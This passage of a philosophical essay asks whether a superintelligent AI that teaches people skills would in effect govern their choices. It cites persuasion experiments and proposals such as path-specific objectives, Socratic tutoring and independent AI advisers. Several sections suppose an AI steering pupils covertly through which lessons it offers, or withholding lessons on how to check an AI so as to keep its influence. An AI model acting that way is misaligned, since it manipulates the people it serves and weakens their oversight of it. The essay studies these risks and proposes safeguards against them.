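Sixty people would make the same choice after either course. If the teacher knew which course would lead each of the other 40 to accept, it could assign courses to get as many as 60 acceptances or as few as 20, a steering range of 40 points. Two courses with the same average acceptance rate could still give such a teacher a lot of control if they won over different people.

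### When selecting becomes governing

A steering range is a power that a teacher can have without using. To conclude that a superintelligence must govern people even if it only boosts them, we need to show that it can't avoid selecting what to teach, that it makes the selection because of the effects it forecasts, and that its pupils can't contest the selection.

Teachers can hardly avoid choosing what to teach, because an hour spent on false alarms can't also be spent on small risks. Rousseau raised a similar objection to his own advice to leave young children largely untaught, noting that a pupil who learns nothing from his tutor will learn from somebody else.

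In *The Will to Empower*, the political theorist Barbara Cruikshank asks how liberal democracies produce citizens who can govern themselves. She treats the citizen as a particular kind of subject, formed by teaching programmes and social services that constrain people as well as enable them. For example, a class that teaches unemployed people to write job applications gives them a useful skill, but it also presents unemployment as a problem each of them should solve alone. A class on forming a trade union would build a different skill and probably a different sort of citizen.

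Cruikshank's argument is a good reason to look closely at anything presented as empowering people. But if shaping people's abilities and outlook is enough to count as governing them, then every evening class governs its students, and calling a superintelligence's teaching "governing" wouldn't identify what is special about it. In the narrower sense used so far, governing also depends on why the teacher chose what to teach and whether anyone can contest that choice.

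The teacher's reason can be hard to establish. A superintelligence might know both forecasts and still pick the false-alarm course because people come across misleading test results more often than anything the other course prepares them for. One way to check is to ask whether it would switch courses if the two forecasts were swapped. If it would, it picked the course for its effect on people's choice about the scan; otherwise it didn't. But outsiders can't easily run this check, and a clever teacher could find a respectable educational reason for whichever course it preferred.

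As with Carolyn's layout, a pupil can contest the choice of lessons only if she notices it and has a way to object or somewhere else to learn. Someone who took the false-alarm course was told nothing false, so she could complain only about missing the other course, which she may never hear of.

A superintelligence would govern people's choices if it picked the small-risks course to fill the clinic and its pupils had nowhere else to learn. A village school whose only teacher buys the cheapest textbooks gives its pupils little chance to object, but it doesn't govern them, because nobody picked the books for the choices they would lead to. A charity might teach the small-risks course because it wants more people scanned. It doesn't govern them either if it says so and a rival group advertises the false-alarm course next door, because people can then contest its influence.

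### The tutor who governs a free pupil

In *Emile*, his 1762 treatise on education, Rousseau describes and recommends a teacher who meets all these conditions. The tutor arranges the boy's surroundings, work, play, pleasures and pains, but gives him no orders. "Let him always think he is master while you are really master," Rousseau advises. He says Emile should do only what he wants, but should want only what his tutor wants him to do.

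Rousseau assumes that the tutor knows beforehand how each thing he puts in front of Emile will affect the boy's will, and says Emile should never take a step that his tutor hasn't foreseen. Rousseau also expects Emile to stop looking for his tutor's faults, because children look for faults to escape control they dislike, and Emile won't feel controlled. He counts this as an advantage of the method, but it also means that Emile will never contest anything.

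Yet Emile does become competent. Instead of formal reading lessons, he receives short notes inviting him to a dinner or a boating party, and he can't always find someone to read them to him. By the time somebody does, he has missed the treat. So he tries to read the next note himself and works out half of it, something about going to eat cream tomorrow. A modern advocate of boosting would approve, because the boy wants the skill, works for it and will keep it.

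Rousseau did this because he thought that a child who acts only on orders leaves the thinking to his teacher and becomes helpless without him, while a child who argues with his teacher learns mainly to bargain. He wanted Emile to grow up judging for himself. But the case shows that the same lesson can both build a competence and govern the person who acquires it, so it isn't enough to check that a superintelligence's pupils are becoming more capable.

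Rousseau's tutor is fictional, and a real tutor's predictions would soon go wrong. A superintelligence would have a better chance of making its predictions come true.

### How far can open influence move people?

Experiments on persuasion by AI give little support to the idea that a teacher who works openly would have less power than Emile's tutor because people could see the influence and resist it.

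In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters an AI assistant for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's assistant worked in arguments against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever they fit naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary assistant for the eight weeks, then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

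The covert campaign moved opinion by about 1 percentage point on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, a change that could be chance. The open conversation with a chatbot moved it by 21 points, measured straight afterwards. People changed their minds even though they could tell the chatbot was trying to persuade them. They rated it far more likely to be doing so than a chatbot that talked about autumn.

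The covert campaign was weak partly because it had few chances to make its argument. Four in ten people in that group never saw the argument, even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about economics. When the assistant raised the subject, it typically wrote about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments like the open conversation probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people to sit through an argument.

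That is less reassuring about a teacher, because pupils come to it for a lesson and it sets the topic. Velez and colleagues also ran a test more like teaching, in which they paid people to discuss social media with the assistant. Some people got a balanced account of the good and bad sides of social media, and others got a rosier one. The rosier account shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and three weeks later the difference was still 0.10.

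People also seem to be poor judges of what a persuasive AI tells them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI systems moved people's views on British policy questions about five points further than the debaters did. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI that beat them, so its advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver.

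People's views shifted more in conversations with more checkable claims, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People who heard a higher share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with an AI raised the average gift by about 21p, compared with about 7p for talking with a professional canvasser.

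Requiring honesty narrows the steering range. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had language models argue for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. Models that were free to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Telling them to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting the theories. But most facts about a conspiracy theory count against it, while the facts about the invented scan count both for and against having one, so an honest teacher would keep far more of its power to steer choices about the scan.

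Telling people that a machine is behind a message doesn't seem to help much. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which such labels made messages no less persuasive, although most people believed the labels.

The communication researcher Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The two invented courses are hard to classify this way, because a pupil can inspect every reason her course gives her but not the ones it leaves out.

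There are good reasons not to read too much into these experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect on their views had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion on this scale outside studies. The experiments also measured opinions, whereas a course teaches a skill, which may last longer because people keep using it.

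The trial with opioid patients may come closest to measuring how far the choice between two boosts can steer people's decisions. The patients' later treatment depended partly on which of two honest explanations of the risks they got.

### Skills that pupils turn on their teacher

Advocates of boosting can reply that a skill, unlike a default, can be used against whoever taught it. Someone who has learned to count false alarms can check how often the superintelligence's own warnings have come true. She might notice that it warns her most strongly about the things it would prefer her to avoid.

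One could answer that the forecast already includes people like her. Some of the 25 per cent who accept the scan after the false-alarm course presumably do so because they used the skill in a way the course didn't encourage. If the teacher foresaw that too, their independence doesn't change the result it selected.

But this answer relies heavily on the forecast, and lessons can have effects that teachers don't expect. In La Fontaine's fable of the crow and the fox, the fox flatters the crow into singing and catches the cheese that falls from its beak. Children are supposed to learn to beware of flatterers, but Rousseau observed that they laugh at the crow and like the fox, so they learn to use flattery to get what other people have. A superintelligence might well predict how a child will interpret a fable. It is much less clear that it could predict everything she will do with a general skill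 over 40 years, in situations that don't exist yet, among other people who are also using what they have learned.

So the reply has some force for broad skills and very little for narrow ones. Abstinence-only education, for example, gives teenagers almost nothing they could use against it. The teacher also decides which broad skills to offer. A superintelligence that wanted to keep its influence could teach medicine, budgeting and cookery very well but never teach people how to check up on an AI. Like Hertwig and Ryall's policymaker, it might do this only to keep its options open.

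A skill can make it easier to contest the teacher's choice of what to teach, even when it doesn't change what the student decides. If the woman who took the false-alarm course starts asking what else she could have learned, she may still refuse the scan, but the teacher is less able to govern her. Her skills help with this only if they help her see that the teacher selected what she learned, and knowing how to count false alarms doesn't do that unless she thinks to count the teacher's own false alarms.

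### Is this any different from school?

Education has always been selective. Parents choose schools and governments choose syllabuses, often without consulting the children, but we don't usually say that a geography teacher governs her pupils. If a superintelligent teacher also selects what people learn, perhaps it raises no new problem.

This is a good reply to anyone who objects to selection as such. It is weaker against the objection that a superintelligence could accurately forecast how its teaching would affect people's choices, and that people would have no alternative teacher. Human teachers can't forecast that accurately. There are also many of them, they disagree with each other, and people can find out what a teacher is doing and object if they dislike it.

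Parents who object to what a school teaches sometimes go to court. *Freedom of Religion and Children* (LaFollette, 1989) discusses a case in which fundamentalist parents in Tennessee sued a school board over reading books that they thought conflicted with their faith. Those parents could read the books, identify the ideas they objected to and put their case to somebody other than the school. Parents whose child had a superintelligent tutor might find nothing objectionable on any page, because the tutor could influence the child through which true stories it told and in what order.

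Pupils can't always easily contest their education, though. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) recalls Justice William Douglas's objection that a 15-year-old had a right to be heard about her own education. Her parents and the state had argued over her future in open court, but she had little say in it. Perhaps human schooling sometimes comes closer to governing than we like to admit, in which case its long history isn't much of a defence.

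Pupils may also be less inclined to argue with a machine than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some people thought they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, and changed their minds more as a result. Many people thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it. If pupils bring that attitude to lessons, they might seldom contest the curriculum, even if they have every right to.

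Some choices need more protection than others. Altman (2025), in *Rights Against Influence and Subversion*, points out that the state may not urge people to adopt a religion but may encourage them to marry or have more children. So people already want some choices protected from encouragement as well as from force. A steering range of 30 points might be tolerable for a choice about a scan but alarming for a choice of religion or a vote.

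### Do different courses lead to the same choice?

A more ambitious reply is that these gaps are temporary. Someone who has taken only the false-alarm course has learned half of what she needs. If she also takes the small-risks course, she will know the same things as people who took the courses in the opposite order, and may choose as they do. General competence might then shrink the steering range by itself.

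We could find out by teaching both courses to two similar groups in opposite orders and then offering everyone the scan. Suppose 41 per cent accept if they learned about false alarms first, and 43 per cent if they learned about small risks first. A teacher that eventually taught both could change the acceptance rate by only two percentage points by choosing the order. But if the figures were 30 and 50 per cent, it could change the rate by 20 points, even though everybody had learned the same things. People's choices would then be path-dependent, meaning that they depend on the order in which people learned things as well as on what they know.

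How people are taught, and in what order, should matter least where there is a right answer. People who learn to count false alarms with a tree diagram ought to get the same number as people who learn with a table. They can still disagree about whether saving 3 lives is worth 10 needless treatments, which more arithmetic won't settle. If a person already has a settled view of how to weigh lives saved against needless treatments, learning more should bring her closer to one particular choice, whatever the order of the lessons. But if the lessons help form that view, two people who started out alike could both end up well informed and perfectly consistent, yet choose differently.

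The fading effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments are mildly encouraging because they suggest that people mostly drift back after a single push. But a long education pushes people repeatedly. A child who learns the violin at six will have practised for years before she meets anyone who might have interested her in chemistry. Some choices are also irreversible. A man who has had surgery after a false alarm can't undo it by learning about false alarms later.

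Because boosts are voluntary, the order in which a teacher offers them can matter more. Someone who has just learned how often medical tests mislead people may see no reason to take another course about health risks, and so miss the one on small risks that would have changed her mind. The teacher could influence her choice just by offering that course second, without hiding it from her.

In 1980, the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that people who have this kind of power over children should respect a child's right to an open future. A two-month-old baby can't walk yet, but anyone who cut off its legs would violate in advance its later right to walk where it likes. Feinberg thought that an education which fits a child for only one way of life does something similar, so schools should send children into adulthood with as many open opportunities as possible. Ideally, he wrote, a neutral state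 would let the largest and most random assortment of influences work on the child without favouring any of them.

Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, replies that nobody could keep a child's future as open as possible. He gives the example of a mother who takes a good job in another city, although her son's new school has no music lessons and teaches one fewer foreign language. The move closes off some of his options but hardly violates his rights. A right to a reasonable range of options is more plausible, but somebody has to decide which options belong in the range, and Millum finds no basis for that decision in Feinberg's argument. In *No right to an open future*, he argues that we don't need the right at all, because a child's interests and other familiar rights already support whatever is justified in it.

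Feinberg did not apply his slogan strictly. He defended the *Yoder* decision because he thought two more years of school made only a small difference to the children but might decide whether the Amish community survived. Bandman finds this inconsistent, since losing two years at that age may put college out of reach. Their disagreement suggests it would be hard to write a rule about openness that a superintelligence could simply follow.

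Even a perfectly open future wouldn't remove the steering range. After either of the invented courses, every pupil can still have the scan or refuse it and has lost no skill or opportunity, but the two courses lead people to want different options. Millum notes that adults have no general right to stop other people from shaping their preferences, so a right that Feinberg derives from adult rights can't protect children's preferences either. The philosopher Kyla Ebels-Duggan, in *Featured Philosop-her*, interprets openness more strictly, as requiring that options seem "live" to the person who has them. That comes closer to the problem, because a pupil who has spent a month studying false alarms may no longer seriously consider having the scan. But a teacher would still have to decide which options to keep live, since nobody can take every possible life seriously at once.

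### Who teaches people to judge the teaching?

A superintelligent teacher could also teach people how to judge lessons, by asking who picked the examples and what a different course would have included. But it would pick the examples for that lesson too. If it added another lesson on judging that one, and kept going, it would still have selected every lesson.

Philosophers of education have long worried about a similar problem. Abdullayeva (2020), in *Educating for Autonomy*, takes one version from the philosopher Richard Peters. Children have to pick up habits and ideas before they can assess them, so it is hard to see how the judgement they end up with can be their own. She mentions B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, in which a whole community is educated as Emile was. Its members may choose anything they like, but they have learned since childhood to like only what they can have.

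Peters thought the problem had a solution, because habits can be intelligent. Someone who takes off her shoes at the door to keep the floor clean can see when the rule has no point, such as when the floor is already filthy, while someone who only copies everyone else can't. Abdullayeva objects that a person may follow a habit intelligently without the habit being authentically hers. For example, a pupil of the false-alarm course might apply her skill with great intelligence and never ask why false alarms bother her so much.

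In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, the philosopher Agnes Callard considers a related puzzle about how adults change their own values. If a person's new values follow from her old ones, she is only working out who she already was. If they don't, it is hard to see how she could have made the change herself. Callard's answer is that someone can act for the sake of values she doesn't fully have yet, by looking up to the person she is trying to become. For example, a man may sign up for a poetry class because he wants to be someone who loves poetry, though he doesn't enjoy any yet.

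This seems a fair description of how people grow, and it means that they can help shape their values without choosing all of them from scratch. But the man in the poetry class based his idea of a poetry lover on examples. If a superintelligence introduced him to most of the people he admires, real or fictional, it may have influenced what he aspires to as much as what he learns.

The chain of lessons does real damage only if each extra lesson leaves the teacher with as much power as it had before. Suppose that a lesson in judging the teaching halves whatever steering range the teacher has. Suppose it also adds two points, because the teacher can slant this lesson as well. A range of 30 points falls to 17 after one such lesson, then to 10.5, then to 7.25, and gradually approaches 4. More generally, if each lesson multiplies the range by r and adds s points, then

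range after the lesson = r × range before it + s

and if r is less than 1, repeated lessons bring the range towards s ÷ (1 − r). The teacher never loses its influence completely, but people needn't reach the end of the chain to be much better off than they were at the start. If r is 1 or more, extra lessons achieve nothing. That could happen if a lesson in critical thinking mostly taught people to distrust the teacher's rivals.

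These figures are invented, and nobody knows what r would be for a superintelligent teacher. It probably depends on whether pupils can test what they learn against something the teacher didn't supply. Emile could have studied logic every day and remained under his tutor's control, because his tutor chose everything he had to reason about. A woman who has learned to count false alarms can do better if she can check what her course taught her against the clinic's own records. But she can't learn from the records whether the course has taught her to mind false alarms too much. To find that out, she would have to talk to people who took a different course, which is possible only if not everyone was taught the same one.

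## What would keep a superintelligent teacher from governing its pupils?

The simplest way to get people to take different courses of action is to let them choose their own. Many people would want that anyway. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that *influential* AI, meaning AI that argues for a position and tries to sway its users, is among the most disliked kinds. About 18 per cent of respondents opposed it, often because they wanted AI to "leave the decision to the human".

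### Letting pupils choose their lessons

In the invented clinic, 25 per cent of people accept the scan after the false-alarm course and 55 per cent after the small-risks course. Suppose pupils now choose between the courses, but the teacher writes the descriptions and, by changing the wording, can get between 30 and 70 per cent of them to pick the false-alarm course. If people respond to a course in the same way whether or not they chose it, between 34 and 46 per cent will accept the scan. The teacher can then shift acceptance by 12 percentage points, compared with 30 when it chooses the course for everyone.

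That is an improvement, but it assumes that both courses are offered. A teacher that controls the catalogue could leave one out, or list it beside nine courses on small risks. A pupil could ask for an unlisted course only if she had some idea that it existed.

Other people could write the catalogue instead. Former pupils seem like good candidates to describe a course, because they know what it was like and have no scans to sell. But the course may also have changed what they care about. Someone who learned from it to worry about false alarms will probably recommend it sincerely.

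### Keeping forecasts out of the teacher's score

Developers could instead try to stop the teacher from choosing lessons because of the decisions pupils will make afterwards. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a way to train an AI so that it gains nothing by influencing "delicate" parts of the world, where it is hard to specify what we want and easy to do harm by deliberate influence. People's political beliefs are an example.

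The method scores each action as if the delicate state had developed as it would have under some default action. If U(a, z) is the score for action a when the delicate state is z, and z₀ is the state that the default action would have produced, then

path-specific score of a = U(a, z₀)

In their example, an AI agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is so slow that it earns the agent only 1 point. The short path is worth 10, but a man is standing on it, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes him into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent calculates its score as if he were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing him and takes the long path. If he falls in by accident, it will take the short path, because it can respond to changes that it had no reason to cause.

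A teacher could work the same way. Suppose that it gets a point for each pupil who masters a skill and another for each who accepts the scan, and that 45 out of 100 pupils would accept without any lessons.

| Per 100 pupils | False-alarm course | Small-risks course |
|---|---|---|
| Master the skill | 80 | 60 |
| Accept the scan | 25 | 55 |
| Ordinary score | 105 | 115 |
| Path-specific score, with acceptance fixed at 45 | 125 | 105 |

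The ordinary teacher picks the small-risks course because it brings more pupils to the clinic. The path-specific teacher picks the false-alarm course, and would still pick it if the two forecasts for the scan were swapped. So the path-specific teacher isn't governing its pupils' choices in the sense used here.

But only 25 people now accept the scan, 20 fewer than if it had taught nothing. The method removes the teacher's reason to steer people, but its lessons still affect what they choose. Farquhar and colleagues found something similar in a simulated service that recommended articles, where users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Their method slowed the drift in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift. They say the method is safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to be bad.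 They add that stability is hard to prove.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as delicate, and Farquhar and colleagues call this a complicated ethical decision. If the developers listed medical choices but left out pupils' trust in the teacher, the teacher could still gain by picking lessons that made pupils trust it more. Whoever defines mastery also has a new way to steer pupils. A clinic that wanted more scans could write an easy test for the small-risks course and a hard one for the other. The teacher would then favour the small-risks course because pupils could master it more easily, even if its goals had nothing to do with scans.

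### Which of her preferences should count?

Fixing the score at what pupils would have chosen anyway also treats those choices as the right reference point. An untaught woman might accept the scan only because she has never heard of false alarms. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study the general problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Developers usually train an AI to satisfy preferences as if they were fixed, but preferences change and the AI can help change them.

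In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the AI shows him some anyway, he counts it as a loss of 100, but he becomes a conspiracy theorist and values each later exposure at +100. An AI that adds up his satisfaction at each moment breaks even after two rounds and comes out ahead from the third, so it converts him, and he ends up pleased.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which of a person's preferences an AI should serve, and find a problem with each.

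| What the AI tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Her preferences at each moment | It changes them to ones that are easier to satisfy |
| Her final preferences | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Her initial preferences | It stops her from changing her mind, or pushes her into a life she comes to dislike |
| The preferences she would have had without the AI | It can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her in ways she doesn't want |
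| Her preferences at each moment, without altering how they develop | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Her preferences right now, ignoring the future | It is less capable, and may still influence her, as clickbait does |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Every set of preferences she could come to have | It may act only if none of them would favour inaction, which can rule out everything |

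Rules that forbid influence fit a teacher badly because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, influence may be the whole point of an educational assistant. The rule in the last row looks more promising for boosts. Whatever a woman comes to care about, she will probably be glad that she can read a test result, so a course on frequency trees might well pass. A course that changed how much she minded false alarms might not, since she could end up wishing she had never taken it. But if several courses pass, the rule may not determine which to teach, and the teacher would then keep some of its steering range.

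Later work tends to seek to limit influence rather than eliminate it. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that developers should regulate how AI affects people's values over time, so that people endorse the changes on reflection and manipulation is limited. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates legitimate changes of preference, which an AI should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore, and argues that telling them apart requires understanding what caused them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to a whole population whose values are changing.

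A limit on influence would also be hard to set. Suppose a rule lets the clinic's teacher change the share of pupils who accept the scan by at most 10 percentage points from the 45 per cent who accept it untaught. The small-risks course raises the share by 10 points, so the teacher may offer it. The false-alarm course lowers it by 20, so the rule bans it, although everything in it is true. The people who set the limit would then be governing pupils in the superintelligence's place, because they would be deciding which true things pupils could learn based on how the lessons changed their choices.

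### Giving people more power

Developers could also give the AI a positive aim, to increase people's power to reach whatever goals they have. One measure of this is empowerment, which the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005. It is the channel capacity between a person's actions and later states of the world. Channel capacity normally describes how much information a noisy telephone line can carry. Here a person's actions are the message, and what happens afterwards is what comes out at the other end:

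empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S′) over all ways of choosing A

A is her action, S′ is the later state, and I(A; S′) is how many bits of information S′ carries about A. If each action reliably leads to a different state, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states she can reach. Empowerment is an attractive goal because an AI can try to increase it without knowing what she wants.

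Suppose a woman can either leave her savings in her current account or move them to a savings account, so her empowerment is 1 bit. The AI then gives her a panel of eight buttons, two for those options and six for new investments. Her empowerment rises to 3 bits, but she has learned nothing about money. If the AI takes the panel away, her empowerment falls back to 1 bit.

The problem is worse if the buttons are unlabelled. Her empowerment is still 3 bits, because it depends on whether the buttons lead to different outcomes, not on whether she knows which is which. But she has only a one in eight chance of picking the investment she wants.

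Competence can also rise while empowerment stays the same. Someone invited for a scan can accept or refuse, so she has 1 bit of empowerment both before and after taking either the false-alarm course or the small-risks course. A measure of her power over whether she has the scan therefore doesn't capture what she has learned, or the 30-point difference in acceptance that the teacher's choice of course could make.

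A better measure would test what she can do alone. An examiner could name one of the eight outcomes at random, take the AI away and see whether she can bring it about. That would reward the AI for teaching her, but the randomly chosen goals wouldn't be her own. If the examiner used her own goals instead, the AI could raise her score by teaching her to want things that are easy to get.

People also give up options on purpose. A woman who has a child gives up many other lives she could have led, so an AI that maximised the number of states she could reach later might have a reason to talk her out of having one.

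### Asking questions instead of steering

Perhaps the teacher could influence people without aiming at any particular conclusion. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) proposes AI that works like a good philosophy tutor. Such a tutor makes sure a student has faced the main questions about a subject, then helps her work out an answer she can defend.

Koralus wants people to reach what he calls erotetic equilibrium, in which a judgement would survive an appropriate range of further questions. For example, someone in a hurry orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would order the same thing if he thought about his health or the delivery time. But if the app shows him a big sign with today's most popular dish, he may order that for fear of missing out, and regret it on reflection. The sign has then displaced a stable judgement. A good question helps people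 reach one, and Koralus argues that the resulting change of mind belongs to the person who answers, whoever asked.

For the scan, a Socratic teacher would ask how many people with a positive result are ill, and how a 3-in-1,000 chance of being saved compares with the risks people worry about. Someone who had worked through both questions would be harder to steer than someone who had taken only one of the courses.

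No one has time for every good question. Koralus thinks trying to seek them all out would paralyse people, so he asks them only to respond to those that come up. A teacher that decides which questions come up therefore keeps a good deal of power. He accepts that a tutor's own view guides which questions a student explores, though the student may answer them differently. He also accepts that "the sophist can superficially resemble the philosopher", so the form of the conversation doesn't guarantee anything, and the tutor must itself be seeking the truth.

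Koralus wants users to choose whose questions the tutor asks, rather than leaving that choice to the tutor. Communities that care about a subject develop a shared sense of which questions anyone with an opinion on it should have considered. Koralus calls a structured set of such questions an inquiry complex. A patient could combine one from cancer doctors with one from people who had needless treatment. She would own her AI system, which would keep her thoughts private, and she could change it or switch to a competitor.

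This proposal seems to me the most promising account of what the teacher should do in a lesson, because it directly limits the teacher's power to leave things out. It does less to limit the teacher's control over emphasis, since a tutor that must raise 12 questions can still spend an hour on one and a minute on each of the others. The proposal also depends on communities continuing to think for themselves. If their members all learned the subject from the same superintelligence, their lists might differ very little from the one it would have written.

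### Setting the rules and stepping back

In his 2009 essay *Free to Optimize*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence could improve the background rules people live under, keep them stable, and leave people to make what they can of their own lives. Courts similarly follow precedent partly so that people can predict the law and plan around it, even when a judge might do better by deciding a case afresh.

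A superintelligence might, for instance, require every invitation to a scan to state the benefits and harms as numbers of people, and then give no individual advice about scans. Koralus argues that a government must distinguish between acting and leaving things alone, because a liberal government "must omit to stop many things". A superintelligence that followed Yudkowsky's suggestion would need to make the same distinction, even where it could foresee what people would do.

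Banning tailoring would do little to reduce the teacher's power over the average outcome. In the invented clinic, having to set one course for everybody would only cut the teacher's steering range from 40 points to 30.

People can object more easily if a superintelligence teaches everyone the same course than if it teaches each person differently. Koralus points out that if an AI influences everyone differently, people have no shared experience to argue about in public. With a common course, they can compare notes, and critics need to examine only one course. A rule that stays in place for 20 years will also apply to choices that nobody foresaw when it was written, which makes it harder to use the rule to steer people toward any particular choice.

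Somebody would still have to give the superintelligence the right to set the rules. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that having the right objectives doesn't give an AI authority over people, and that assuming it does "mistakes performance for authorization". A background rule affects far more people than a lesson does, so it arguably needs more consent. The superintelligence could draft rules for a parliament to accept or reject, but it would then be teaching the legislators.

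In a more radical version, the superintelligence would withdraw once people can govern themselves. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that manage shared fisheries, forests and pastures without private ownership or central control. The successful ones tended to have clear boundaries, rules that members helped make, monitoring, and penalties that started small. A superintelligence could look for similar signs of self-government, such as whether a town settles its own disputes, and do less as those signs appear.

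If a superintelligent teacher decided when people were ready to do without it, and wanted to keep its influence, it could always find another skill they lacked. A withdrawal date fixed in advance, like a licence to nudge that expires unless somebody renews it, would at least require those who wanted the teacher to stay to make the case for it. The teacher could withdraw from one subject at a time, for six months at first, so that people found out what they couldn't do while they could still ask for help. But complete withdrawal would also deprive people of whatever the superintelligence did better than they could, including finding cures for diseases. Few people would accept that loss for the sake of their autonomy, and it isn't clear that they should.

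### Asking another AI to check

If the teacher stays, pupils could check it with AI advisers of their own. For example, a woman's adviser might notice that her course never mentions false alarms and find her a course that does.

Today's AI agents are themselves easy to influence. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) gave eight language models a game that people had already played. Players chose between baskets of prizes and spent points to see what was in them. The models were much more susceptible than people to nudges such as a suggested or default basket. Asking the models to reason step by step, or showing them how people had played, didn't solve the problem.

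Their susceptibility didn't always hurt them. When the game offered a default basket, four of the models averaged 179.5 points, compared with about 175 for people. The four averages were identical, which suggests that these models took the default almost every time. They did well because whoever set the default had usually picked a good basket.

Newer models reason more, but that hasn't fixed their susceptibility to nudges. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested 3,600 agents, built on six models, in a simulated grocery shop. Each agent chose between two products in six categories. In some runs the shop preselected one product, and in others it labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction. *Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues, 2026) then ran a similar experiment on three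 decision models, a new kind of AI that picks from a list of options without writing anything.

| Agents | Chose the preselected product | Chose the product with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, little or no reasoning | 92% | 96% |
| Language models, high reasoning | 86% | 98% |
| Decision models | 97.5–99.9% | 75–96% |

More reasoning made the language models a little less likely to accept a default and a little more likely to follow the crowd. That is worrying in an adviser meant to check a superintelligent teacher, because the teacher would be much more likely to offer the adviser plausible reasons than a preselected option.

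Without a nudge, the decision models chose the target product 47 to 49 per cent of the time. They may still have had preferences, which would cancel out because Kaltenpoth and colleagues made each product the target in half of the runs. Choosing groceries is also a low-stakes task, and an agent with no instructions about brands loses little by accepting the shop's suggestion. The experiments don't show that the same agents would accept a bad pension, or miss a gap in a course when asked to look for one.

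Several advisers would be better than one if they made different mistakes. Suppose each has a 60 per cent chance of noticing a slanted course. Three independent advisers would all miss it only 6.4 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If they shared blind spots, they would all miss it 40 per cent of the time, and a pupil who consulted all three would feel safer but be no safer than with one. Koralus warns that models trained on the same data can have the same vulnerabilities, so advisers of different brands may not provide independent checks.

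An adviser clever enough to keep up with a superintelligent teacher could also govern the pupil. The pupil would do better with advisers whose makers want different things, much as patients benefit when a charity that promotes scans has a critic. Simpler advisers could also help without outthinking the teacher. For example, they could compare the lessons that thousands of pupils received and report that people with good insurance heard much less about false alarms.

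### What a developer says it wants

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists mostly of instructions for how the company's models should behave. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it also includes commitments to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. OpenAI also promises that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never use system messages (the background instructions a model receives before a conversation) to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity.

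These commitments mostly restrict motives, as path-specific objectives do. They would stop a teacher from picking the small-risks course because OpenAI had shares in the clinic, but not from moving acceptance by 20 points as a side effect of a course it chose for good educational reasons.

The *Model Spec* is also choice architecture. Apart from a few hard rules, it sets defaults that users or developers can change, which OpenAI describes as the assistant's best guess when nobody has stated a preference. One default is objectivity, which only an explicit instruction can override. That seems sensible, but most people will never change it or know that they could, so OpenAI's guess about what a good answer looks like will shape many conversations.

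Published aims also don't show how models behave. OpenAI writes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the *Model Spec*. Training can lag behind changes to the document or teach something that contradicts it. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently elsewhere. Training on users' ratings could widen the gap between aims and behavior, because users may rate disempowering conversations highly, as Sharma and colleagues found with Claude.

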